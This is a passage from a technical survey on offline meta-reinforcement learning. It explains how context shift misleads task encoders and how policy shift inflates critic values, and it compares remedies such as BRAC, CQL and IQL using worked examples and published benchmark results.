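# Distribution shift when offline meta-reinforcement-learning agents are deployed in new online environments

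## How these agents are trained, deployed and tested

Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded experience from many related tasks, so that it can solve a new task of the same kind after a short trial. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Meta-reinforcement learning does this across a family of tasks, so that the agent learns to adapt quickly to a new one. "Offline" means that the agent gets no live practice during training. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) names robotics, healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where live practice is costly or unsafe. In these areas, logs from other controllers may be the only training data available.

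An agent trained on data from other controllers must work from data it gathers itself in a new environment, and the two can differ greatly. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. It has two main forms here: the agent may misidentify the new task because its own data differ from the training data (context shift), or it may choose actions that the logs never covered (policy shift).

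### Tasks, policies and recorded data

The field writes each task as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions taken one step at a time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the notation

M = (S, A, P, ρ₀, R, γ).

S is the set of states, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and A is the set of actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

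A task family is a set of such processes with the same states and actions but different rewards or transitions. For example, one family might include running at 1 metre per second and at 2 metres per second, and another might include walking with a light body and with a heavy one. The agent never receives the speed or weight as input, so it must infer this value, or something equivalent, from experience.

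Each training task has a dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), collected by a policy called the behaviour policy. In published experiments, the researchers make these policies themselves. Gao and colleagues run soft actor-critic, a standard online learning algorithm, separately on every task, save the policy at intervals, and use each saved version to collect 50 trajectories. Other researchers keep all the data the learner generates during training, from its first poor attempts to competent performance. In both cases the data for a task come from an agent that was training on that task, so the dataset reflects the policy that collected it as well as the task. The exploration policy, by contrast, is whatever policy the trained agent uses to gather its first data in a new task.

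### Training without interaction

The standard agent has three networks. The context encoder, q(z|c), takes a context c, a batch of transitions from one task, and outputs a short vector z, the task representation. Gao and colleagues embed each transition separately and average the results, so the order of the transitions doesn't matter. For a simulated running robot, their z has 20 numbers and is computed from 100 transitions during training. The other two networks, the policy π(a|s, z) and the critic Q(s, a, z), which estimates the future reward of an action, take z as an extra input.

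Without z, one policy could not serve the whole family of tasks. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two navigation tasks with goals in opposite directions. The same state requires opposite moves, and the two tasks' updates to a shared policy can cancel to zero. Adding z as an input removes the conflict, provided z differs between the tasks. *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this by treating the task's identity as a hidden part of the state, so that if z represents that identity faithfully, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

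A training step goes as follows. The program picks a handful of training tasks and draws from each dataset one batch of transitions as context and another for learning to act. It computes z from the context and updates the encoder. Then it updates the critic by shrinking the squared error

(Q(s, a, z) − r − γ Q′(s′, a′, z))²,

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′ and Q′ is a lagging copy of the critic. The estimate for one step thus has to agree with the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Last, it updates the policy to choose actions with a high Q, minus a penalty for straying from the behaviour policy. That penalty is a guard against policy shift, and the recipe goes by the name of BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic). The program repeats all this many thousands of times, and the agent does not take a single step in any environment.

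Methods differ mostly in how they train the encoder. FOCAL, a 2021 method that nearly every later paper uses as a baseline, trains it to produce similar representations for contexts from the same task and dissimilar ones for contexts from different tasks. Newer agents keep this basic structure but add parts such as a learned model of the environment.

### From an empty context to a final policy

At deployment the weights of all the networks stay fixed. The agent adapts only by changing z.

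The agent enters the new task with an empty context, so it cannot compute z and must start arbitrarily. Gao and colleagues have it take random actions for a set number of steps. A more common practice, taken from online meta-reinforcement learning, is to draw the first z at random and act as if it were correct. Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) start from a z of all zeros in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*.

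From there the procedures are similar. The agent repeatedly adds its new transitions to the context, computes a new z with the encoder, and acts on that z to collect more transitions. Some methods update z after every step and others after every episode. When the exploration budget runs out, the agent computes a final z from all the transitions it has collected, and experimenters score the policy π(a|s, z) with that z. In-context reinforcement learning follows the same procedure with a sequence model, using a transformer's prompt in place of z. The prompt starts empty and fills with the agent's own history.

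For most of the loop, the agent explores using the learned policy conditioned on a provisional z, so a bad early guess of z affects the data used to make the next guess.

### The offline test and the online test

Experimenters test these agents in two ways. In the offline test, the context for a new task comes from a stored dataset of that task, collected the same way as the training data. In the online test, the agent starts with no context and gathers its own, using the loop above. In both tests, the final policy then runs in the simulated environment, and its score is its return, the sum of rewards over an episode.

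Gao and colleagues tested FOCAL with stored context and with context it collected itself. With its own context, its average return fell from −4.4 to −14.9 on a simple navigation problem and from −45.7 to −69.5 on the running robot. The average return of an offline version of PEARL, an older online method, also fell on both tasks. Only the source of the context differed within each comparison, so the results clearly show that the agent's own data are harder for it to use.

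Only the online test resembles deployment, because a new task does not come with a dataset. In these benchmarks, the offline test uses stored data from an agent trained on the test task itself, often for a million steps. Anyone who had that agent would have little need for the meta-learned one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference*, still give their agent a small dataset from each test task and let it interact with the task only for scoring. Jeong and colleagues define the problem itself as adapting to a new task "without further interaction".

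The offline test score is useful as a rough ceiling on online performance. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both scores in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*. On a task of walking in a given direction, FOCAL drops from 194 offline to 115 online, while their own method goes from 236 to 230. Li and colleagues use a test between the two, in which policies trained on other tasks record the context in the test task. The encoder then sees unfamiliar behaviour, but the agent still does not gather any of its first evidence itself.

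### The usual test-beds

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few simulated control problems, most of them built on the physics simulator MuJoCo.

Point-Robot is the simplest test environment. A point starts at the centre of a semicircle of radius 1 and must reach a goal somewhere on the arc. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A sparse version gives a reward only when the point is within 0.2 of the goal, so at most positions the reward doesn't indicate where the goal is.

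In Half-Cheetah-Vel, a two-legged runner must match a target speed v*. Qian and colleagues give the reward as −|v − v*| − 0.05‖a‖², where v is the actual speed and the second term penalizes motor effort. In Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot must move in a target direction, and the reward grows with its speed in that direction.

In the Hopper (one leg) and Walker (two legs) families, by contrast, the goal is always to move forward and stay upright, but the physics change between tasks. Qian and colleagues multiply body mass and ground friction by 1.5 to the power u, with u between −3 and 3, so a robot may weigh between about 0.3 and 3.4 times its normal amount. Because the reward function is the same in all these tasks, the agent can tell them apart only by how its body responds.

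Meta-World is a set of 50 problems for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pushing an object. Its ML1 setting varies the positions of objects and goals within one problem. In ML10 and ML45, agents train on 10 or 45 problems and are tested on five others, which is far harder. Researchers usually report success rates.

A typical experiment draws 40 tasks from a family and uses 30 for training and 10 for testing, as Gao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues do. Li and colleagues use 20 and 20. Wang and colleagues use 40 and 10 for Meta-World but only 8 and 2 for MuJoCo. Most of these test tasks are similar to tasks in the training set. For example, 30 target speeds between 1 and 3 lie about 0.07 apart on average, so a test speed is nearly always close to a training speed. Some experiments therefore also exclude part of the range from training and test on tasks from that part,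 which are called out-of-support tasks.

### What a return does and does not tell

Many of the returns are negative because some tasks define the reward as the negative of an error. The best possible score on these tasks is zero, so a negative return does not in itself indicate failure. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, FOCAL's return of −45.7 over a 200-step episode is an average loss of about 0.23 per step from speed error and effort combined. A return of −69.5 is an average loss of about 0.35 per step.

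Comparing returns between papers is a different matter. These are the published averages for FOCAL on two test-beds that go by the same names everywhere:

| Source | Test | Half-Cheetah-Vel | Ant-Dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | stored context | −45.7 | – |
| Gao and colleagues | own context | −69.5 | – |
| Li and colleagues | stored context | −22 | 217 |
| Qian and colleagues | stored context | −36 | 194 |
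| Qian and colleagues | own context | −57 | 115 |
| Jeong and colleagues | tasks within the training range | −69 | 589 |

One algorithm scores 115 or 589 on Ant-Dir depending on who ran it. Experimental settings vary between papers. Gao and colleagues draw target speeds from 1 to 3, Qian and colleagues from 0 to 3, and Nakhaei and colleagues let their cheetah run at up to 10 in either direction. The datasets and the number of training tasks also differ. Returns are therefore comparable only within the same experiment, where every method had the same data. Even there, small gaps mean little. In the online test on Half-Cheetah-Vel, Qian and colleagues report −60 ± 19 for their method and −57 ± 7 for FOCAL over three random seeds, a difference too small to rank the two methods.

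### Mutual information

A return also scores the encoder and the policy together, so a low one does not show which of them failed. To discuss z by itself, researchers use mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If Point-Robot has eight equally likely goals, the uncertainty about the task is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the goal. The mutual information between z and the task is 3 bits if z identifies the goal, 1 bit if z reveals only which half of the arc the goal is on, and 0 if z is unrelated to the goal. Computing exact values is impractical for the output of a neural network, so methods that raise or lower mutual information use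 estimates and bounds.

The same formula applies to z and the behaviour policy, and a representation can score high for both the task and the policy. If each of the eight datasets shows a point moving straight to its goal, a z that records only the direction of movement carries the full 3 bits about the task, even though the encoder has not used the rewards.

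## Context shift and why the encoder misreads online data

An encoder that works well on stored data can fail on data the agent collects itself, because a different policy collected the stored data. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), which introduced PEARL, notes that modern meta-learning methods assume the data used for adaptation will follow the same distribution in training and at test time. An online learner can satisfy this assumption by training on data it has just collected, but an offline learner can't, because its exploration policy doesn't exist until training is over.

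### The factor that changes at deployment

A context is a record of steps, so its probability is a product over steps. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write this product out for training and for deployment. In training, with βᵢ as the behaviour policy of task i, it is

p(c) = ρ₀(s₁) · ∏ⱼ βᵢ(aⱼ|sⱼ) · Rᵢ(rⱼ|sⱼ, aⱼ) · Pᵢ(sⱼ₊₁|sⱼ, aⱼ),

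where Rᵢ(r|s, a) is the probability of receiving reward r. At deployment the exploration policy πₑ takes the place of βᵢ:

p(c) = ρ₀(s₁) · ∏ⱼ πₑ(aⱼ|sⱼ) · Rᵢ(rⱼ|sⱼ, aⱼ) · Pᵢ(sⱼ₊₁|sⱼ, aⱼ).

Context shift is the difference between these two distributions.

Only the policy that collects the data differs. The task still gives the same rewards and next states when the agent takes the same action in the same state. But the new policy changes which states are recorded as well as which actions, since a robot that turns left records the states on its left.

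None of this would matter for an encoder that relied only on Rᵢ and Pᵢ, because they define the task, but training does not specifically encourage this reliance.

### A shortcut through the actions

During training, each context's label is the dataset it came from. In the usual benchmarks, each task has its own dataset, collected by its own behaviour policy or policies, so identifying the behaviour also identifies the task. An encoder can therefore get as low a loss by recognising the behaviour as by working out the task. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, make this point about FOCAL, whose loss only trains the encoder to tell datasets apart. If states and actions are enough for that, the encoder can ignore the rewards.

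Li, Vuong and colleagues (2019) say in *Multi-task Batch Reinforcement Learning with Metric Learning* that they were the first to highlight the problem. They trained a separate policy on each dataset, then trained one network containing an encoder to imitate all of them. The separate policies performed well and the imitation loss fell, but the combined policy did badly even on the training tasks. When the task was to run in a given direction, the robot often ran in the wrong one. They attribute this to the encoder having learned P(Z|S, A), the task given states and actions, instead of P(Z|S, A, R), which also takes account of rewards. They inferred this from the robot's behavior and did not measure it inside the encoder, but it fits both the falling imitation loss and the poor performance. Identifying the task from states and actions alone works on stored contexts but fails on the random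 actions the robot took at the start of each test.

### Point-Robot

In Point-Robot, the behaviour policies head straight for their goals, so an encoder can identify the goal from the direction of a single step. Identifying it from rewards is harder. The reward depends only on the distance to the goal, and every goal is equally far from the start, so the reward at the start is the same in all tasks. Once the point has moved, one reward narrows the goal down to at most two places on the arc. Another reward from further along the same straight line leaves the same two candidates, so the encoder needs a reward from off that line to tell them apart. It would therefore have to combine positions and rewards across several transitions.

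Gao and colleagues trained the offline version of PEARL on such data and plotted its behavior in a new task. The agent's random initial z represents some direction, so the agent moves that way. The resulting context shows steady movement in one direction, which in the training data always meant that the goal lay in that direction. The encoder therefore outputs a z for a goal there, and the final policy goes to it, so the random initial z determines where the agent ends up.

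The rewards along the way contradict the guess. Suppose the goal lies at 150 degrees on the arc and the initial z points to 30 degrees. When the agent reaches the arc, it is about 1.73 from the goal, so its reward is −1.73 instead of the zero it would have received with a correct guess. Collecting more data the same way doesn't help, because each new z sends the agent back along the same line.

Random movement can also mislead such an encoder. Li, Vuong and colleagues give an example with two training goals whose datasets cover separate patches of the plane. An agent moving randomly in the first task visits more of the second task's patch than of the first's, so the encoder picks the second goal.

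### The same failure in log-odds

Bayes' rule shows how large the error can get. Take two candidate tasks, A and B, and write pᵢ(r, s′|s, a) for the probability of an outcome in task i, that is, Rᵢ times Pᵢ. Dividing the training probability of a context under A by its probability under B cancels the starting state, and taking logarithms turns the product into sums:

log [P(A|c) / P(B|c)] = log [P(A) / P(B)]
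 + Σⱼ log [β_A(aⱼ|sⱼ) / β_B(aⱼ|sⱼ)]
 + Σⱼ log [p_A(rⱼ, sⱼ₊₁|sⱼ, aⱼ) / p_B(rⱼ, sⱼ₊₁|sⱼ, aⱼ)].

The middle line is the policy term and the last line is the outcome term. On training data, the policy term is good evidence of the task. If the policy for task A usually goes left, a context full of left moves probably came from task A. At deployment, the term is not evidence of the task, because the explorer chooses each action from the current state and what it has recorded so far, with the same probabilities whichever task it is in. The true ratio is therefore 1 at every step, and its logarithm is 0. An encoder that has learned the training formula keeps adding a term that should be 0. *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025) traces the fragility of most existing methods to this kind of inference and proposes a method that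 drops the policy term.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The behaviour policy goes left with probability 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, and the two tasks are equally likely beforehand. The agent is in task B, and its explorer happens to go left five times. The outcome of each move favours B by 3 to 1.

| | Each step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | 9 to 1 for A | 59,049 to 1 for A |
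| Outcome term | 3 to 1 for B | 243 to 1 for B |
| Both terms | 3 to 1 for A | 243 to 1 for A |
| Outcome term alone | 3 to 1 for B | 243 to 1 for B |

The policy term makes the encoder almost certain of the wrong task after five steps that would otherwise make it almost certain of the right one. More data of the same kind strengthen the error, and after twenty left moves the odds for A, the wrong task, are about 3.5 billion to 1.

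Whether the encoder recovers depends on how the explorer moves. With these numbers, the encoder settles on the wrong task in the long run only if the explorer goes left more than three quarters of the time. If the explorer picks left and right equally often, the policy terms cancel on average and the outcomes determine which task the encoder infers. The danger comes from an explorer that consistently behaves like another task's behaviour policy, as a learned policy does when it acts on a wrong z. Sparse rewards increase this danger because most steps then carry no outcome evidence to offset the policy term.

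Real encoders only loosely approximate Bayesian inference. FOCAL produces no probabilities, and an encoder that averages over transitions gets the same sign as one that sums them but doesn't grow more confident with every step. Five left moves in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under task B's behaviour policy, so the encoder may never have seen actions and outcomes conflict like this, and nothing in training then determines what it should output. The z it produces may not correspond to any task. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (Pong, Nair and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar diagnosis, describing the problem as a distribution shift in the space of z.

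### Changing only the source of the context

FOCAL's returns dropped when Gao and colleagues replaced stored context with context the agent had collected itself, which was early evidence that context shift harms performance. Offline PEARL's return fell from −5.1 to −17.8 on Point-Robot and from −123.0 to −162.8 on Half-Cheetah-Vel. A Point-Robot episode lasts 20 steps, so a point that never left the start would score −20, only slightly worse than offline PEARL with its own context.

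Another possible explanation for this result is that an agent's own data contains less information about the task than data from a policy trained on that task. An experiment by Yuan and Lu largely rules this out, at least for Half-Cheetah-Vel. They gave each trained agent context from three sources: the test task's stored data, policies trained on other tasks, and uniformly random actions. Besides FOCAL, they tested a supervised encoder trained on the true task parameters, such as the target speed, which an agent would not normally have.

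| Test-bed | FOCAL: own data | FOCAL: other tasks' policies | FOCAL: random | Supervised: own data | Supervised: other tasks' policies | Supervised: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | −38.0 | −204.1 | −41.6 | −31.6 | −32.1 | −37.6 |
| Ant-Dir | 110 | 54 | 90 | 136 | 132 | 150 |
| Point-Robot | −6.1 | −7.3 | −8.6 | −4.9 | −5.8 | −5.3 |
| Walker-Param | 225 | 193 | 246 | 233 | 221 | 222 |
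| Hopper-Param | 196 | 200 | 204 | 269 | 252 | 254 |

On Half-Cheetah-Vel, contexts from other tasks' policies severely reduce FOCAL's performance but barely affect the supervised encoder, so they must contain enough information to identify the target speed, which FOCAL's encoder fails to extract. Random actions barely affect FOCAL, though they are no more skilful than those policies. The log-odds account predicts this pattern, because a cheetah running steadily at another task's speed provides strong false evidence, while random flailing doesn't point to any particular task. It also helps that each dataset recorded a learner's entire training, including its clumsy early attempts, so near-random behaviour probably appeared under every task.

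Point-Robot fits this pattern less well, because random context hurts FOCAL more there than context from other tasks' policies. Yuan and Lu place the goals in a square, and in their version an optimal policy scores around −5 and a random one around −9, so a score of −8.6 is close to total failure. They note that the datasets for different goals barely overlap in this environment. A random walk may therefore happen to enter a region that one task's dataset covers, as in the two-goal illustration, or one that no dataset covers.

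Qian and colleagues report more recent comparisons on tasks with dense rewards (a reward at every step). The table gives each method's return with stored context, then with context the method collected itself. CSRO is Gao and colleagues' method, UNICORN comes from the information-theoretic framework of Li, Zhang and colleagues, and MetaSTAR is Qian and colleagues' own method.

| Test-bed | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
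|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 194 → 115 | 141 → 109 | 210 → 140 | 236 → 230 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −36 → −57 | −38 → −57 | −32 → −56 | −33 → −60 |
| Hopper-Param | 253 → 245 | 236 → 242 | 296 → 289 | 276 → 279 |
| Walker-Param | 116 → 84 | 28 → 54 | 103 → 117 | 140 → 139 |

The gap is large on Ant-Dir for every method here except MetaSTAR. Some of MetaSTAR's advantage may come from its exploration, since its test procedure starts with random actions. On Cheetah-Vel all four methods lose about 20 to 27 points. MetaSTAR loses the most, so even a method designed to resist context shift can perform worse because of it on one of the simplest test-beds. On Hopper-Param the differences are within the noise. On Walker-Param they go in both directions and are very weak evidence, given three random seeds and standard deviations as high as 86.

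### When the shortcut does no harm

The policy term vanishes if the same policy collects the data for every task. Then β_A equals β_B, the actions carry no information about the task, and the encoder has to identify it from outcomes. Something close to this can happen unintentionally when similar behaviour works for every task in the family. The Hopper and Walker tasks share one goal, so their behaviour policies probably resemble one another far more than those of Ant-Dir, which run in many different directions. Gao and colleagues likewise find the shift most serious on Point-Robot and on Ant-Goal, where the ant must walk to a point on a circle, and they give the same reason.

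However, a small gap doesn't prove that the encoder has identified the task. If one gait works tolerably for both light and heavy bodies, a wrong z barely lowers the return. The returns on Hopper-Param and Walker-Param are therefore not enough to tell whether the encoder infers the physics correctly or the policy hardly needs it to.

In some settings the shortcut is reliable. Li, Vuong and colleagues give the example of Atari games, where each game has distinctive images, so an agent can recognise the game from the screen without looking at the rewards, even at deployment. They also explain why online training on robot tasks tends to correct the problem. An agent that mistakes task B for task A goes where A's data usually lie, and the new transitions enter B's dataset. The datasets come to overlap, so the agent can no longer identify the task from states and actions alone. This correction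 doesn't happen offline, because the agent adds no new transitions to the dataset.

Varied data can achieve part of the same effect in advance. Suppose that half of the trajectories in each task come from a policy that chooses left or right at random. Five left moves then have a probability of about 0.31 in task A's data and 0.016 in task B's. The policy term falls from 59,049:1 to about 20:1, and the outcomes outweigh it by roughly 12:1.

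Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, argue that earlier benchmarks hid much of the problem by collecting each task's data with many saved versions of a policy. Real logs may come from only one or two controllers. Their simplest example has two pendulum tasks, one with normal gravity, where the data come from a policy that scores 100, and one with doubled gravity, where the data come from a policy that scores 50. They then supply context from a normal-gravity policy that also scores 50. Most of the methods they test perform poorly, and FOCAL's encoder doesn't reliably place the context with the normal-gravity task. A difference in skill between the policies that collected the two datasets is enough to cause this confusion, even when the tasks don't involve running in different directions.

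They also varied the number of saved policies behind each dataset, using one, three or five. Their tasks change the gravity or joint damping of simulated robots, and they tested each agent with its own context and with context from saved policies left out of training. On the two-legged walker, FOCAL loses less from the switch to unfamiliar policies as the training data become more varied:

| Saved policies per task | Gravity: own context | Gravity: unseen policies | Damping: own context | Damping: unseen policies |
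|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1260 | 972 | 3409 | 2142 |
| 3 | 1585 | 1331 | 1941 | 1619 |
| 5 | 2182 | 2319 | 2222 | 1943 |

As policies are added, the loss under changed damping falls from 37% to 17% to 13%, and the loss under changed gravity disappears. This support is modest because the standard deviations are around 300 points and the cheetah shows no such trend. Adding policies also changes the quality of the data the agent learns to act from, which may be why the damping scores drop overall.

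Jia and colleagues also claim that the shortcut is worse when tasks differ in physics than when they differ in rewards. That seems to conflict with the small gaps on Hopper-Param and Walker-Param, but Qian and colleagues built those datasets from a learner's whole training history, while Jia and colleagues deliberately used few policies.

A long training history does not guarantee safety either. FOCAL collapsed to −204.1 on Half-Cheetah-Vel and dropped sharply on Ant-Dir, even though the datasets for both were complete training records. A learner with a target speed of 1 metre per second may pass through hundreds of policy versions and still have little reason to practise running at 3. Its data are varied but hardly overlap with data from the faster tasks, and the policy term shrinks only where datasets from different tasks contain the same behaviour.

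## Policy shift and how it differs from context shift

An agent that identifies a new task correctly can still act badly in it because of policy shift, the difference between the actions its policy chooses and those in the offline data. Policy shift also occurs when an agent learns a single task offline without a context encoder, and most remedies come from that simpler setting.

### How an unrecorded action gets a high value

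The critic's target for a recorded transition, r + γQ′(s′, a′, z), includes one of its own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping. The state s′ is in the data, but the current policy chooses a′. If the dataset has no transition where an agent took a′ or a similar action in s′, no target corrects Q(s′, a′, z). Its value then depends on how the network extrapolates from other actions.

Extrapolation overestimates some action values and underestimates others, but the policy is trained to choose high-value actions, so it tends to pick overestimated ones. The overestimate then enters the target for the previous state and spreads to the targets for earlier states. An online agent would try the action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. Li, Yang and Luo (2020) write in *FOCAL* that the values can diverge because offline training lacks this correction.

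A hypothetical example with one state and two actions shows the effect. Going left pays 1, going right pays 0, both lead back to the same state, and γ is 0.9. Every transition in the dataset goes left. Going left forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and no policy can do better. Suppose the critic has learned this value but extrapolates a value of 12 for going right. The policy switches to the right, and the next target for left becomes 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. Both estimates come from the same network, so raising one tends to raise the other. If the estimate for right stays at 1.2 times the estimate for left, the values develop like this:

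| Critic updates | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 43.3 |
| 50 | 1,043 | 1,251 |

The resulting policy always goes right and earns nothing. Further training inflates the values. More data from the same behaviour policy would not help, because those trajectories would all go left too.

If we now subtract 5 from the score of any unrecorded action, both when the policy chooses and when the critic computes its target, right scores 12 − 5 = 7 against 10 for left. The policy then goes left, and the target stays at 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A penalty of 1 would be too small, since right would still lead with 11. But a penalty can also make the policy miss a better action. If going right actually gave a reward of 2 per step, it would be worth 20, and the same penalty would still send the policy left, for a value of 10.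 The dataset is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which penalty is correct.

A critic shared across a family of tasks has more opportunities for this error, because one task's dataset may cover an action that another's lacks. In Ant-Dir, the data for running east contain many eastward strides with high values, and the data for running west contain few. Li, Yang and Luo point out that a critic cannot distinguish two tasks if their representations are too close. The high value of an eastward stride can then carry over to the westward task, whose data provide little to correct it.

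Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates the problem in a related kind of agent, which trains on one dataset and must then perform well on many reward functions without practice. Its critic also takes a task vector as input. Jeen removed every leftward action from a maze dataset and trained the agent to reach two different goals. After a million training steps, the standard critic overvalued the missing actions and the agent reached neither goal. An agent whose training lowered the values of missing actions reached both. In a separate comparison, predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and poorer, even though the policies' returns were low.

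### Three ways to restrain the policy

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the BRAC penalty for single tasks, and FOCAL brought it into offline meta-reinforcement learning. With a task representation, the critic minimises

(r + γ[Q′(s′, a′, z) − αD(π(·|s′, z), β(·|s′))] − Q(s, a, z))²,

and the policy maximises

Q(s, a, z) − αD(π(·|s, z), β(·|s)), averaged over its own actions a.

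Here β is the behaviour policy of the task, D measures how far apart the two action distributions are, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(a|s, z) − log β(a|s) over the policy's actions. It becomes very large when the policy often takes actions that β almost never takes. The true β is usually unknown, so the program first trains a network to imitate the data and uses that network in place of β. A simpler variant applies the penalty only to the policy and not to the critic's target.

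Wu, Tucker and Nachum compared many versions on four simulated robots and found that simple ones did about as well as elaborate ones, while the strength of the penalty mattered much more. They searched over five strengths and six learning rates and kept the combination with the best returns in the simulator, which a truly offline learner can't do. Li, Yang and Luo likewise found that the best settings varied widely between task families.

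*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, the critic's values can diverge even when the policy update includes a penalty. The two-action example suggests how. Suppose the penalty applies only to the policy and keeps the probability of going right at 6%, but the critic's value for right is three times its value for left. Each update then multiplies the value of left by 0.9 × (0.94 + 0.06 × 3) = 1.008 and adds a small amount, so that value still grows without limit. *BRAC+* also penalizes the critic's gradients to prevent this.

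Conservative Q-learning (CQL) acts on the values directly. In the form with a task representation, the critic minimises

κ(E_π[Q(s, a, z)] − E_D[Q(s, a, z)]) + ½E[(Q(s, a, z) − r − γQ′(s′, a′, z))²],

where E_π averages over the policy's actions, E_D averages over recorded actions, and κ sets the strength. The first part lowers the values of actions the policy prefers and raises those of recorded actions. In the example, each update lowers the value of right for as long as the policy goes right, and no recorded transition pulls it back up. Once the policy goes left, both averages cover the same action and cancel. Qian and colleagues use a version of this critic in MetaSTAR to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned model of the environment.

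Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking about unrecorded actions at all. It adds a network V(s, z) for the value of a state, and Nakhaei and colleagues use it with a task representation. V minimises

E[|τ − 1(Q′(s, a, z) < V(s, z))| · (Q′(s, a, z) − V(s, z))²],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is expectile regression. With τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is equally far too high. If the data for a state contain two equally common actions worth 10 and 0, ordinary regression (τ = 0.5) gives V = 5, while τ = 0.9 gives V = 9. V thus approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic's target becomes r + γV(s′, z), which contains no a′ for the policy to choose. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving each the weight exp((Q − V)/T), so that actions better than the state's average count for more.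 The temperature T controls how strongly.

Nakhaei and colleagues tried three remedies with the same method of learning z. The third, TD3+BC, adds an imitation term to the policy's objective and so resembles the simpler variant of BRAC. These are some of their results over six seeds, on new tasks within the training range:

| Test-bed | CQL | IQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir (return) | 781 | 863 | 732 |
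| Cheetah-Speed (return) | 813 | 751 | 621 |
| Finger-Speed (return) | 970 | 962 | 209 |
| Hopper-Mass (return) | 584 | 588 | 159 |
| Door-Open (% success) | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| Handle-Press (% success) | 60 | 93 | 77 |

CQL and IQL are close on most tasks, and TD3+BC fails badly on several. All three ran with default settings, and Nakhaei and colleagues suspect that tuning the imitation term for each environment would help TD3+BC. Even so, the gaps are large enough that a low return does not necessarily mean the encoder is poor. Most papers on context shift use BRAC for every method they compare. This makes the comparison fair but does not show how much of each score depends on BRAC's penalty.

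### Telling the two shifts apart

Context shift and policy shift both come from data that other policies collected, but they affect different networks.

| | Context shift | Policy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Network that fails | Context encoder | Critic, and the policy trained on its values |
| Unfamiliar input | Transitions gathered by the exploration policy | Actions missing from the data for that state and task |
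| Stage | Deployment, when the agent computes z | Training, when the critic's targets use the policy's actions; the bad actions appear at deployment |
| Isolating intervention | Keep the trained agent and change only the source of its context | Supply stored context and change only the treatment of unrecorded actions |

Supplying stored context in the offline test removes context shift but not policy shift, so the score still reflects the damage from overvalued actions. A low score doesn't prove policy shift, because the encoder may also misidentify a new task even when the context resembles its training data. Changing the critic's penalty while keeping the encoder and stored context fixed separates these two explanations.

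A wrong z can cause policy errors, so the gap between the offline and online tests does not measure context shift alone either. Suppose the encoder mistakes a heavy walking robot for a light one. The policy pushes too weakly, and the robot sinks into postures that are rare in the data for heavy bodies. The critic then has little basis for ranking the actions that might help it recover. Both the wrong z and the poor choice of action lower the return, although only the context changed between the tests.

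Reducing policy shift can also worsen context shift. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to what the behaviour policies did in whichever task z currently indicates. In Point-Robot, such a policy walks straight to the guessed goal, which by the log-odds calculation produces the most misleading context the agent could gather. A stronger penalty can therefore raise the offline score and lower the online one. Qian and colleagues call the two shifts "coupled" for related reasons. In their tests, the conservative critic helped in many settings but slightly lowered the return on Hopper-Param.

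The literature doesn't always separate the two terms this way. Qian and colleagues use "policy distribution shift" for unsupported actions, as here. Elsewhere, "policy shift" can mean that different policies collected the training and test contexts, which is context shift as defined here. A paper's claim to have reduced policy shift may therefore be about the encoder or the critic, and readers can usually tell which from the loss function it changes.

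### Value errors from shared features

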